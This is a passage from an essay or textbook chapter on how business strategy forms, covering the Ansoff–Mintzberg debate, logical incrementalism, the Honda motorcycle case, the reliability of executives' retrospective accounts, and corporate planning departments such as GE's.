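Ansoff next argued that emergent strategy suits only some environments. An organization can learn as it goes if conditions change gradually and more slowly than it can respond. If they change faster, it has to start responding before the need is obvious. Mintzberg's advice seems the opposite, since he recommended design for stable conditions and learning for unstable ones.

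Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate how fast an environment changes from how predictable it is. A drug company knows years ahead when its best patent will expire, and it may need a decade to develop a replacement, so it has to plan even though the change will be sudden and large. A clothes shop can't foresee next summer's colours, but it can order small batches and reorder whatever sells. Mintzberg allowed for design in predictable conditions, so he could have accepted Ansoff's case for planning in a business like the drug company and still argued that one like the shop should learn by acting.

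Neither side of the debate had a good answer for changes that are too fast for trial and error and too unpredictable to plan for. Sometimes an organization can buy an option, as an energy company does when it pays landowners for the right to build wind turbines on their land later, but for many decisions no such option is available.

Ansoff also argued that trial and error is expensive, because analysis can rule out bad ideas before anyone pays to try them. Suppose the bakery chain has five ideas for a new business, exactly one of which would work, and each trial costs $2 million. If it tries them in random order, it will need three trials on average, at a cost of $6 million. Now suppose that analysts charge $1 million for a shortlist of two ideas to try first:

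- If the shortlist always includes the good idea, the chain needs 1.5 trials on average and spends $4 million in all.
- If the analysts do no better than drawing names from a hat, the shortlist includes the good idea 40% of the time, and the chain spends $7 million on average.
- The analysis pays for itself if the shortlist includes the good idea more than 60% of the time.

So Ansoff was right that even fallible analysis can save money when trials are costly. But if each trial cost only $500,000, even a perfect shortlist would cost more than it saved. The calculation also assumes that the chain goes back to the other three ideas when the shortlist fails. If stating a strategy makes managers cling to it, as Mintzberg feared, some chains will stay with the shortlist instead.

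In his reply, Ansoff said that he belonged to a "holistic" school, which had moved beyond his 1965 book and dealt with the abilities an organization needs to make a strategy work. Mintzberg never engaged with this part of the reply. Moussetis (2011), in *Ansoff revisited*, argues that scholars largely overlooked Ansoff's later work, including its empirical findings. When Puyt and Antoniou asked Mintzberg about the holistic school in 2025, he remembered nothing about it.

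Critics have also misread Mintzberg. His *Mike—you should have been here yesterday* quotes a 2007 interview in which Michael Porter, a Harvard professor known for his methods of analysing industries, took him to mean that nobody should develop a strategy beforehand, and completely rejected the premise. Mintzberg did not hold that view, since he recommended design under some conditions, although a title like *Learning 1, Planning 0* makes the misreading easy.

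### Logical incrementalism

James Brian Quinn, a professor at Dartmouth College's business school, had described a position between design and learning more than ten years before this exchange. He studied major strategy changes at ten large corporations, including General Mills, Xerox and the glassmaker Pilkington, mainly by interviewing executives closely involved in them. He published the results in three articles between 1977 and 1980 and in the book *Strategies for Change* (1980).

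Quinn found that these companies rarely wrote down their full strategy in one place. Acquisitions, reorganizations and dealings with government each moved at their own pace, and the top executives gradually fitted them together. He called this "logical incrementalism". The executives had a broad direction in mind but committed to it in small steps, each as late as they could, to use the best information.

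In the third article, Quinn's *Managing Strategic Change*, one executive says, "Typically you start with general concerns, vaguely felt." The executives then talked to people outside the usual reporting lines and commissioned studies that committed no one to act. They backed small trial projects and looked for partial solutions that few colleagues would oppose. When they met resistance, they often waited. They tended to announce explicit goals only after parts of the strategy were in place, because an earlier announcement would have given opponents something specific to attack and closed off alternatives.

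General Mills, the American food company, is one of Quinn's clearer cases. When James McFarland became chief executive in the late 1960s, he wanted to make a good company great, but thought his managers should decide what that meant. He took about thirty-five of them away for three days. On the first day they agreed on broad financial goals, and small groups discussed what makes a company great to shareholders, employees, suppliers and the public. On the second day they compared General Mills with that standard, and on the third they discussed how to close the gap.

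The retreat did not produce a list of companies to buy. Over the following years, managers surveyed possible fields for acquisitions, became comfortable with some, and bought companies in those fields. By the mid-1970s General Mills owned seafood restaurants and clothing businesses as well as food brands and toy makers.

McFarland's method overlapped with Andrews's, since the second day of his retreat was close to a SWOT analysis, but his managers settled less before they acted. Andrews would have wanted a complete strategy by the end of the retreat, whereas McFarland left with some financial goals and his managers' agreement that the company needed to change. In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, this was an umbrella strategy. Someone who had read the minutes could have predicted that General Mills would buy companies, but would have been unlikely to predict that it would buy Red Lobster.

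### Muddling through

Two decades earlier, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom had defended small steps that need not follow a common direction. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. One approach would be to list every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the safety of small savings, and decide how much of one is worth giving up for more of another. The official would then compare all possible policies, from strict central control to a completely free market. Lindblom called this the "root" method and thought it impossible for any complex problem.

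In the alternative, which he called the "branch" method, the official picks a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and considers only a few others. The official compares a handful of policies, most of them close to the present one, chooses among them, and expects to repeat the process soon. The official chooses aims and means together, because people often discover how much they value something only when they have to give up something else for it.

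People who choose policies this way don't have to agree on their aims. In Lindblom's example, liberals in Congress supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, and conservatives supported it because they wanted to reduce union demands for private pensions. Lindblom also expected that if one agency neglected a value, another agency or interest group would defend it.

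Quinn's executives, by contrast, hoped that their small steps would add up to something they wanted. They kept the steps small because they lacked information and support. Lindblom's officials need only agree on the next step, so a series of steps can lead to an outcome that none of them would have chosen at the start. They may also, as Lindblom acknowledged, miss good policies that are very different from the present one.

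Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis has held up well. That doesn't settle whether small steps are the best alternative, because an official who can't compare every policy could still try a bold one. Ansoff evidently took the criticism seriously. The economist John Kay recalls that Ansoff included Lindblom's article in an anthology on business strategy, and that it is the only piece in the book still widely cited.

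### Direction beforehand or afterwards?

An executive looking back on a series of small steps can nearly always find a direction in them. Johnson warned in *Managing Change* that managers often describe their own work as logical incrementalism, but that this doesn't mean they behave that way. Quinn's interviews have this weakness, because he asked executives about changes they had already made and had an interest in presenting as purposeful.

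We can't tell from a company's moves alone whether it has a direction. If the moves keep cancelling one another out, it probably has none. But moves that all go the same way may simply be responses to the same outside pressure, as the American escalations in Vietnam were.

Better evidence would be a record that predates the steps and is specific enough to rule some of them out. A company's rejected proposals are especially useful. The direction was affecting executives' choices if they turned down profitable acquisitions because these did not fit it, but probably not if they bought whatever looked profitable and affordable.

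A researcher could test this. Suppose a company considered twenty acquisitions over ten years. The researcher gives readers the direction the company recorded at the start and a description of each target, then asks which ones the company bought. Someone tossing a coin would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time, so a reader who did that well probably learned something from the recorded direction or the descriptions. To find out which, the researcher needs a second group of readers who see the descriptions and the company's earlier purchases but not the stated direction. The difference between the two groups' scores measures how much the direction helps predict what the company bought.

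General Mills would be a difficult case for this test, because almost any purchase is compatible with wanting to be a great company. It had also bought the maker of Play-Doh in 1965, before McFarland took over, so someone who knew only its past could have guessed that it would buy more toy makers. The surveys of possible fields are more promising evidence, because managers made them before the acquisitions and could have used them to exclude some industries. General Mills spun off its toy and clothing businesses in 1985, which casts doubt on whether the diversification was wise, but not on whether McFarland's managers intended it.

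### Mixtures of design and learning

Most later writers recommend some combination of design and learning. In *Reflecting on the Strategy Process* (1999), Mintzberg and Lampel concluded that the various schools describe both different processes and different parts of the same one. Huy and Mintzberg argued in *The Rhythm of Change* (2003) that dramatic change from the top, systematic change and organic change from below each work badly on their own. Puyt and Antoniou conclude that most organizations need both planning and learning. These views are sensible but hard to test unless someone specifies which mixture suits which situation.

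In *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, Mintzberg proposed that a leader's vision or people's experience first produces the strategy, and formal planning then works out the details. If he is right, outsiders should trust a plan more when it extends something the organization already does. The bakery chain's plan to expand its office lunches would be a safer basis for a forecast than its plan to sell frozen dough, which it had never tried.

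James Fredrickson and Terence Mitchell tested whether the right amount of analysis depends on the environment. In 1984 they asked executives at 27 companies in the unstable sawmill industry how they would handle a hypothetical strategic decision, and found that companies with more exhaustive processes performed worse. Fredrickson used the same approach with 38 companies in the stable paint industry, where the more exhaustive ones tended to perform better. This supports Mintzberg's view that design suits stable conditions. But the two industries differ in many ways besides stability, and poor performance may lead companies to analyse more.

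Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 study covered eight microcomputer firms in a rapidly changing industry. The firms that decided fastest considered more alternatives and used more information than the slow ones. The fast firms relied more on current figures about their operations and markets than on long-range forecasts. Rapid change may therefore reduce the value of prediction without reducing the value of analysis.

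Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The Art of Continuous Change*, compared how six computer firms developed one new product after another. The more successful firms fixed priorities and responsibilities but gave developers a lot of freedom over the design. They explored the future with many cheap experiments, such as trial products and alliances, and moved from one project to the next at regular intervals. Brown and Eisenhardt found that this approach worked better than either planning the future in detail or just reacting to events. Six firms in one industry are a small sample, but if the pattern is general, it should be easier for an outsider to forecast when such a firm will release its next product than what the product will be.

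## Did Honda plan its success in the American motorcycle market?

Mintzberg used Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market as his evidence when he answered Ansoff in 1991. Business schools have taught the case as a triumph of either planning or improvisation. Both sides accept the main facts but disagree about what Honda's managers had in mind and how much that mattered.

### From 1,315 motorcycles to 227,600

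Soichiro Honda, an inventive engineer, founded the Honda Motor Company in 1948, and Takeo Fujisawa joined a year later to run the business side. In 1958 the company launched the Super Cub, a light motorcycle with a 50cc engine. Fujisawa then chose to expand into the United States. Kihachiro Kawashima, the sales manager who had surveyed foreign markets for him, had preferred to start in Southeast Asia. He nevertheless moved to Los Angeles in June 1959 to run a new subsidiary, American Honda.

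*Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) draws on company interviews and a surviving member of the team. It reports that Kawashima started with 300 motorcycles: Super Cubs, 125cc Benlys, and 250cc and 350cc Dreams. According to Honda's own history of the subsidiary, it aimed to sell 1,000 a month and had sold 170 by the end of 1959.

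In 1960 the larger machines began to break down, because Americans rode them harder than Honda's engineers had allowed for. Kawashima recalled them and shipped them back to Japan, which left him with the Super Cub. It sold at $250, and American Honda reached 1,000 sales a month in May 1961, twenty months after it began selling. Its annual sales rose from 1,315 in 1960 to over 40,000 in 1962 and 227,600 in 1965. They fell in 1967 and 1968, then recovered as Honda brought out new, larger models. By 1974 Honda had 43% of the American market.

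### The Boston Consulting Group's explanation

British manufacturers' share of that market fell from 11% in 1968 to 1% by 1974. According to Hansard (1975), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the government had spent or committed nearly £24 million on the industry in two years. The government commissioned the Boston Consulting Group, an American consultancy, to assess the industry's prospects, and published the resulting report, *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry* (1975).

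The consultants relied on the "experience curve", the idea that a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number made doubles. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A company that has made eight times as many motorcycles as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the rival's. It can charge less than the rival's cost, sell more and get further ahead.

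In the consultants' account, Japanese companies built up this advantage in small motorcycles at home, where they still sold 96% of their output in 1960, and then used it to enter foreign markets. They later did the same with larger machines. British companies made this easier by giving up each size of motorcycle as it became unprofitable.

Mair (1999), in *Learning from Japan?*, points out that the consultants had no data on Honda's costs and used prices instead. Prices did fall as output accumulated, but they can also fall because profit margins shrink. Since accumulated output only rises, anything else that lowered prices over those years would have produced a similar curve. Mair also found that only two short passages of the report dealt with Honda's arrival in America. A Harvard case study based on the report added many details and made Honda's entry look much more like a clear strategy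 being carried out.

### Pascale's interviews

Richard Pascale, an American management scholar who had studied Japanese companies, doubted that Honda had worked this way. He interviewed the executives who had set up American Honda and published their account in 1984 in *Perspectives on Strategy*. Kawashima told him that Honda had entered the United States with no strategy beyond finding out whether anything would sell there. Kawashima had a rough target of 10% of American motorcycle imports. Fujisawa authorized $1 million without discussing profits or a deadline, but the Japanese government let the company take only $250,000 out of Japan, half of it in goods.

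The executives said they had expected the larger machines to sell best. In Kay's retelling, Soichiro Honda was especially confident because their handlebars looked like the eyebrows of Buddha. The staff used Super Cubs to get around Los Angeles, passers-by asked about them, and a buyer from the retailer Sears approached the company. But the team promoted the Super Cub seriously only after the larger machines had failed.

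Even the slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" came from a student assignment. Kawashima preferred a rival proposal, and American Honda's sales director had to persuade him. According to the company's own history, however, Kawashima saw at once that the slogan would work.

Pascale concluded that the consultants had mistaken a series of errors, lucky breaks and quick responses for a plan. Mintzberg went further and argued that proper planning would have ruled out the small motorcycle from the start.

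### The 1996 exchange

*The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (Mintzberg, 1996) brought the two sides together in the *California Management Review*. Michael Goold, a co-author of the 1975 report, explained that the consultants' job was to find out what British companies could still do in an industry in crisis. He accepted that they had not studied how Honda formed its strategy. He asked what Pascale and Mintzberg would have advised instead, and presumed they would have suggested trying out new models to see what sold, which a nearly bankrupt industry could not afford.

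Mintzberg replied that a managerial purpose was no excuse for getting the history wrong, because managers would learn the wrong method from a mistaken account. They would shut themselves in their offices and analyse competitors, whereas Honda's people had learned by riding their own products around an American city. He meant that companies should put themselves where the market could surprise them, not that they should experiment at random.

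This is a good answer to how to find a new product, but it's less useful to a British manufacturer in 1975 that needed to know whether it could match Japanese costs on any size of motorcycle. Mintzberg also noted that the British industry kept declining after the report. As Mair objects, this doesn't show that the advice was bad, because the industry was already collapsing when the consultants arrived.

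Rumelt had written a teaching case based on the report, but he thought neither side had settled whether Honda's expansion was intentional. A cost advantage can explain why a company keeps winning, even if nobody planned to acquire it. The accidents of 1960 can explain how Honda's success began, but they don't rule out a coherent logic behind the next twenty years. In his second look at the case, Pascale proposed that learning comes before planning. On this view, Honda succeeded with small engines by accident and only later set out to exploit them as a strength.

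### Seven versions of Honda

Mair compared seven influential interpretations of Honda and concluded that each school had selected the parts of the company's story that suited its own theory. Several came from consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, who attributed Honda's success in 1975 to accumulated volume, in 1990 to rapid product launches and in 1992 to skills such as managing dealers. All seven left out Honda's crises, including one in 1954 that nearly ruined it and the collapse of American sales in 1966. Mair suspects that consultants and academics compete by offering simple ideas that contradict the prevailing ones, but he did not test this.

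Mair's own theory is that Honda is unusually good at combining opposites such as planning and learning. This is hard to disprove, because any large company will have done some of both over forty years. His reconstruction of events is more useful, as it shows that much of what the two sides say is compatible, often because they were answering different questions. Pascale's interviews are mainly about what Honda intended for America, and the consultants' figures are mainly about why Honda could exploit the opening once it appeared. Both sides had less to say about why Americans wanted a small motorcycle.

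### What did Honda intend for America?

Fujisawa intended to enter the American market because he believed that a product that succeeded there would succeed everywhere. It is less clear what he and his colleagues expected to sell. In *The Industrial Divide in the History of the US Motorcycle*, Otahara cites two documents that contradict the executives' story. One is a 1958 report by the Japan Machinery Federation, which put the 1957 American market for low-cost utility motorcycles at 53,148, nearly all of them European. Kawashima read a report from the federation on the American market and later called it the beginning of it all. The other document is Honda's internal newsletter for March 1959, which predicted that the company's smallest motorcycle would be the most in demand in America because most dealers there had reacted well to it.

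However, according to an internal American Honda report from the period, quoted in Honda's *Cub Stories*, nobody had expected small bikes to sell well in such a large country. The newsletter is better evidence of what people expected, since its writers did not yet know what would happen. But three-quarters of the opening stock were larger machines, and Honda itself describes the Dream and the Benly as its key products that September. Some people at Honda probably had hopes for the Super Cub, but the team in Los Angeles did not build its launch around it.

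Honda did not have a master plan to conquer America with small motorcycles, because it would have led with them if it had. But Mintzberg's claim that planning would have eliminated the Super Cub is doubtful, since a planner who read the federation's report would have found a market of over 50,000 cheap motorcycles a year.

Kawashima's dealings with retailers complicate the question further. In 1960 the retailer Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, equal to about half of American Honda's total motorcycle sales that year. Kawashima refused without consulting Fujisawa. By 1964 he was also making dealers pay before delivery. In Japan, Fujisawa had similarly avoided large distributors, sold through bicycle shops and demanded payment in advance. In a 1998 interview, Kawashima said that before doing anything he would ask himself what Fujisawa would do.

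Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron argue that such decisions were neither deliberate nor emergent, because Fujisawa knew nothing about them but Kawashima was following what he took to be Fujisawa's wishes. These decisions fit fairly easily into Mintzberg and Waters's category of ideological strategy, which rests on shared beliefs and needs no specific orders. Fujisawa's precedents were also less clear than they seem. He had stopped demanding advance payment when he sold the Super Cub in Japan, so the closest precedent was against requiring it. Still, an outsider could have better predicted how American Honda would treat large retailers from Fujisawa's record in Japan than from the company's sales targets.

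### Why did the small motorcycle sell?

In one of its two passages on the early 1960s, the Boston Consulting Group sensibly attributed Honda's sales to machines that were fun, easy to ride, reliable and cheap. The Super Cub also had a quiet engine and, according to Honda, twice the horsepower of competing products. American Honda sold it in sporting-goods shops as well as motorcycle dealerships, many of which were dark and had oil on the floor. The "nicest people" campaign may have helped sales grow after 1963, but it can't explain why annual sales had already passed 40,000.

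The idea of a motorcycle for ordinary people predated Honda. According to Otahara, the trade journalist Norman Shidle met publicity managers from the four leading American manufacturers in 1920 to discuss their shrinking market. Shidle then argued in print that the industry needed a cheap machine for the general public, and that an outsider would probably have to make it. His estimates implied a potential market of over six million motorcycles, when Americans had registered 235,000. The manufacturers' executives ignored him. Otahara concludes that, whether or not Honda planned it, the company's achievement was to do what others had neglected.

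The demand didn't last. American Honda had been selling about 20,000 motorcycles a month, but in 1966 it expected to sell only 8,000 in September and 2,000 in November. Some observers blamed the economy and the Vietnam War, while Fujisawa blamed Honda's failure to update its models. The market for larger motorcycles later grew much faster than the market for small ones, which gives his explanation some support.

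### Why could Honda exploit the opening?

The consultants' account is strongest on production capacity. In 1960 Honda opened a factory at Suzuka, Japan, that could make 360,000 motorcycles a year. At full capacity, it could have produced all the motorcycles American Honda sold that year in little more than a day. Fujisawa had committed to the factory before the American boom, partly to make Honda's costs internationally competitive. Because Honda had deliberately invested in capacity at home, it could meet American demand that it had not counted on.

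Volume was only part of the explanation. Tohatsu led the Japanese market in the 1950s but went bankrupt after Honda overtook it. Honda also cut its costs in the mid-1950s without raising output, as Mair notes, so its costs fell both before and after it reached large volumes.

Honda's ability to recover also mattered. When American sales collapsed in 1966, Fujisawa arranged more bank credit, slowed production and pressed the engineers for new models. In 1969 Honda launched the CB750, a powerful motorcycle with a mass-produced four-cylinder engine. Honda's original hope of selling larger machines to Americans would have looked like a failure in 1962, but by 1974 the company had fulfilled it, though with different machines and a plan it made much later.

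### What can one successful company prove?

Suppose 100 companies enter a foreign market with a careful plan and 100 enter without one, and ten of the planners and five of the improvisers succeed. Planning has doubled the chance of success, but a third of the successful companies still improvised. Studying only one of them therefore cannot show which approach works better. A comparison should also include companies that struggled, and Honda's own history mentions one. When Honda applied to take money out of Japan, the finance ministry objected that a major Japanese car manufacturer had already set up a sales company in America and was in great difficulty.

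Mair compares Honda with Toyota and Mazda to test the claim by the strategy scholars Gary Hamel and C. K. Prahalad that Honda owed its growth to an exceptional skill in engines. In 1990 Honda sold only 9% of the four-wheeled vehicles in Japan, while Toyota, which was better known for its production methods, sold 32%. Mazda also built its reputation on distinctive engines but did less well than Honda worldwide. The three companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it makes engines alone a less likely explanation for Honda's growth.

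Kay thinks there is no true story about Honda and no point in debating what it might be. That seems too pessimistic, because the March 1959 newsletter shows that somebody at Honda expected Americans to buy the small motorcycle.

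## Can executives' later accounts of their strategy be trusted?

Pascale interviewed Honda's executives more than twenty years after the company entered America, and their memories conflict with Honda's newsletter from the time. Much of what researchers know about strategy comes from such interviews. Yet as late as 1985, Huber and Power noted in *Retrospective reports of strategic‐level managers* that the method had received little critical review.

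### How a strategy can appear after the event

Karl Weick, an American organizational psychologist, argued that people often act first and work out afterwards what they were doing, a process he called sensemaking. Suppose someone asks the bakery chain's directors to explain its history, and they look at the cafés and the office lunches and say that the chain set out to feed people who work in city centres. This is a reasonable summary of what the chain did, but it is a retrospective rationalization if they give it as their reason for acting, because they never planned the lunches.

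The directors may be sincere. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Before Richard Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. They later asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

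Errors like these make organizations look more faithful to their plans than they were. The retailer in the earlier example planned ten moves and made twelve, six of them from its list. Suppose that two years later its directors have forgotten two of the four plans they abandoned, and believe they had intended three of the six unplanned moves. They now remember eleven plans and carrying out nine of them. Based on these memories, their follow-through rate would be 82% instead of 60%, and their planned share 75% instead of 50%.

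### Testing executives' memory

In Golden's *The Past Is the Past or Is It* (1992), chief executives reported their firms' current strategies and, two years later, recalled what those strategies had been at the time of the first report. Fifty-eight percent of the recollections did not agree with the original reports, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed systematic, and Golden thought they might come from faulty memory or a wish to present the past in a good light.

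Whether a 58% error rate is worse than guessing depends on how many types of strategy executives had to choose from. With four equally common types, random guesses would be wrong 75% of the time, so a 58% error rate would show that executives remembered something. With only two types, it would be worse than guessing, which would be wrong 50% of the time.

Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and were less pessimistic. They concluded that researchers can use recollections if their measure is reliable (it gives consistent answers) and valid (it captures what they want to know). An unreliable question will produce mismatches even among people with perfect memories. Suppose executives asked to choose among four types of strategy pick the right one 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of the others at random. If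 they answer twice in the same week, the two answers will disagree about 35% of the time. This is a smaller problem for Golden's study because he validated the original reports. If those reports were all correct, the same question would produce mismatches only 20% of the time.

Golden (1997) replied in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, objecting that Miller and colleagues had left out important aspects of the original research and compared it with unsuitable studies. In practice, their positions were close. Miller and colleagues did not want researchers to use recollections indiscriminately, and Golden observed that researchers had kept using them, perhaps with more precautions.

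People remember simple facts much better. *Can Retrospective Reports Provide Accurate Job History Information?* compared older adults' recollections of their careers with what they had reported in earlier surveys. The two matched about 83% of the time on whether someone had been working. They matched less often for jobs held long ago, for short or part-time jobs, and for people who had held many jobs.

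A company's strategy is harder to report than a job, even when the report concerns the present. Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, reviewed two studies that compared managers' views of how stable their markets were with figures on how much those markets had fluctuated. The correlations were all close to zero, and more were negative than positive. But Starbuck and Mezias warned that researchers may create such errors by asking vague questions. When they asked executives whether their organizations were "organic" or "mechanistic", one asked whether this meant "do we grow it or do we make it?"

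Starbuck and Mezias also listed questions that have no factual answer. One was what portion of a firm's competitive actions follow pre-set strategies, which doesn't specify what counts as one action.

### Descriptions that follow the results

Executives asked about their strategy usually know whether it succeeded, and this can affect how they describe the way they worked. The psychologist Barry Staw showed this effect in a 1975 experiment. McElroy (1979) reports in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research* that Staw had students work in groups for thirty minutes, then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Rosenzweig (2007) recounts in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* that the groups told they had done well remembered being more cohesive, communicating better and being more open to change, although all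 the groups had performed about equally well.

Students who have worked together for half an hour have little to judge by except the result, so McElroy and two colleagues repeated the experiment with groups that had a shared history. They found the same effect. This makes it more likely that the effect also occurs in real organizations, although a student group with some history is still very different from a board of directors.

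The students may have been reasoning sensibly. If good communication usually helps a group, then hearing that a group did well is a reason to think it communicated well. But a researcher who finds that successful groups report better communication can't safely conclude that communication causes success, because the reports were partly based on the success they are supposed to explain.

Rosenzweig argues that this "halo effect" has spoiled some of the most popular business research. Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, won praise in the late 1990s for its strategy, its handling of acquisitions and its attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, commentators criticized it for the same things, though Rosenzweig thinks it had changed little. *In Search of Excellence* (1982), by Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, drew on press accounts and interviews to identify eight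 practices that 43 excellent American companies appeared to share. Over the next five years, profitability fell at 30 of the 35 companies for which figures were available.

That decline is weaker evidence for a halo effect than it looks, because companies chosen for exceptional results will usually do less well afterwards, even if the description of their methods was accurate. Rosenzweig's better objection is that the people who supplied the descriptions already knew the companies were successful. More interviews would not have helped, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out in a large sample as random errors tend to.

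### Letters to shareholders

Companies explain their results every year in the letter to shareholders that accompanies the annual report. Hooghiemstra (2003) reviews the research on these letters. James Bettman and Barton Weitz studied 181 of them, published in 1972 and 1974, and found that managers tended to attribute good results to lasting causes inside the company that they could control, and bad results to temporary outside causes that they could not control. In an earlier study of 82 food-processing companies, the less successful ones complained about the weather and government price controls.

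Salancik and Meindl (1984), in *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control*, followed 18 companies over 18 years and found that managers of companies with unstable results claimed responsibility for bad outcomes as well as good ones. When these managers mentioned outside events, they also announced changes of executives, implying that they were dealing with the problem. Salancik and Meindl concluded that managers who lacked real control over results were trying to look as if they had it.

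The pattern also varies by country. In Hooghiemstra's review, Belgian companies took credit for good results but blamed outside and inside causes about equally for bad ones. Unstable Belgian companies were more likely to blame outside causes, the opposite of what Salancik and Meindl found in America.

### Vanity or limited information?

The obvious explanation for these letters is that managers want to protect their reputations or their self-image, but they could produce the same pattern while honestly trying to explain what happened. Managers act to succeed, so when they do succeed, their own actions are a natural explanation. When they fail, their actions don't seem to account for the result, so they look for something that interfered.

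The two explanations are hard to separate even in simpler cases. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, a study of golfers' thinking, cites research in which people correctly recalled 89% of their A grades from high school but only 29% of their Ds. Vanity could explain the difference, but so could guessing, since someone who got mostly As and guesses "A" whenever memory fails will also be right about the As and wrong about the forgotten Ds.

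Researchers have compared good years with bad ones to test whether managers blame poor results on outside causes because they have limited information or because they are protecting themselves. A bad year offers more plausible outside causes, so honest managers should cite them more often than in a good year, while managers protecting themselves would have reason to cite them in both. Bettman and Weitz's results were mixed. Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and da Luz (2010), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives*, report that the explanations of failures fitted the limited-information account and the explanations of successes fitted the self-serving one. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated the study with 208 Singapore reports from a good year and a bad one, and found strong support for the limited-information account.

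Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, studied American gas and electricity companies. They reasoned that regulators would see through attempts to manage impressions, so these companies should make fewer of them. The companies' letters still showed the usual self-serving pattern, which Clapham and Schwenk took as evidence that it comes from how managers think. This is not very convincing, because a utility that wants permission to raise its prices has a good reason to blame outside events for its costs.

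Limited information alone can't easily explain what Salancik and Meindl found at unstable companies. Managers in a volatile business should have had plenty of outside events to point to, yet they seemed reluctant to do so. Salancik and Meindl also found that companies that accepted responsibility performed better later. They thought accepting responsibility had helped, but a company whose market really has collapsed will probably both blame the market and continue to do badly.

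Counting explanations doesn't show which were true, since bad weather really can ruin a food company's year. Comparing a company's results with its competitors' is a better check. If the bakery chain's profits rise 10% in a year when similar chains' profits rise 12%, its directors shouldn't give much credit to their new menu.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and they call for different precautions. If executives are protecting their reputations, they may give a more accurate account when promised anonymity, and their private papers may also contain one. If they are drawing wrong conclusions from limited information, they will give the same mistaken account even when promised anonymity. The evidence that limited information misleads executives is good enough that an interviewer can't assume a candid account is accurate.

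### Which sources deserve most weight?

Documents written before anyone knew the result, such as Honda's newsletter or an investment proposal, deserve the most weight because hindsight cannot have affected them. According to a presentation at the 2014 conference of the European Group for Organizational Studies (EGOS), historians similarly prefer to rely on writings from the time and treat later interviews as testimony. The presentation also warned that such records are selective, since minutes may list a meeting's main points and leave out the discussion behind them.

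A document's date does not by itself make it reliable evidence. Managers write the annual letter to shareholders after the year's results are in, and they write it for investors. The letter is fairly good evidence of what they said they would do next, but poor evidence of why the past year went well.

Independent witnesses, such as suppliers, former employees and officials, are the second-best source. They also know how things turned out, but they usually have less reason to defend the strategy. Asking junior staff can help too, since research that Starbuck and Mezias reviewed found that senior people generally see their organizations more favourably. The witnesses should also be independent of one another. If three people each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a move was planned, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If all three learned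 the story from the same company history, the chance is still only 70%.

Executives' recollections rank last as evidence, but researchers need them because many intentions are never written down. They are most useful when the questions are specific and the researcher can check some of the answers, as Mintzberg and McHugh could at the Film Board after plotting its films by year. Recollections that are unflattering to the speaker also deserve more weight. An executive who admits that a famous success was unplanned is more credible than one who claims to have foreseen it, although a story about luck and quick thinking can be flattering too.

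Research based on interviews and surveys can therefore be quite good at showing how a strategy might form, but it is weak evidence of how much anyone intended or whether the method worked. For example, *How Do Chief Executive Officers Make Strategy?* draws on a survey of 262 chief executives who had attended Harvard Business School. It reports that companies with more structured strategy practices grew faster and were more profitable. But the executives presumably knew how their companies were doing, and some may have remembered a more orderly process because the results were good, a form of halo effect. The study also linked the better performance to the appointment of chief executives with structured styles, which is harder to explain this way. The evidence would be stronger if planning documents from the time confirmed those styles.

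## Did formal planning departments make firms act as planned?

A firm with a formal planning department writes down its intentions, budgets for them and checks its progress every year, so it should be more likely than other firms to act as it intended. Many large American companies set up such departments in the 1960s and 1970s, but by the early 1980s some of the best known were cutting them back.

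### The planning year

A large company usually took most of a year to produce its plan:

1. Staff planners at head office forecast economic growth, inflation and demand in the company's main markets.
2. Top managers set objectives for the whole company, such as raising profits by 10% a year, and sent guidelines to the business units.
3. Each unit wrote its own plan, often for five years ahead. It described its market and competitors, proposed a strategy, and estimated its sales, its profits and the investment it needed.
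4. Planners and top managers reviewed these plans, sent some back for revision and divided the available money among the units.
5. Accountants turned the first year of each plan into a budget, and head office compared the unit's results with it during the year.

The budget made managers take the plan seriously, but it mostly recorded financial figures. A unit that planned to earn $20 million by launching a new electric motor could drop the motor, earn the $20 million by raising the price of an old one, and meet its budget without carrying out its strategy.

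### General Electric

In the late 1960s General Electric (GE) made everything from light bulbs to jet engines, and its sales were growing much faster than its profits. Its chief executive, Fred Borch, hired the consultancy McKinsey, and on its advice GE regrouped its operations into 43 "strategic business units", each with its own plan. Head office then placed every unit on a grid of nine cells by how attractive its market was and how strong the unit was in it. GE gave units in the best cells money to grow. It sold those in the worst cells or expected them to produce cash.

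Borch's successor, Reginald Jones, tried to review all the plans in detail, but later recalled that he and his colleagues could not understand forty-odd plans in depth, however hard they worked. In 1977 he grouped the units into six sectors, whose heads reviewed the plans before he did. Jack Welch, who took over in 1981, said that the system had been excellent when it was new, but that planners then hired more planners and the planning books got thicker.

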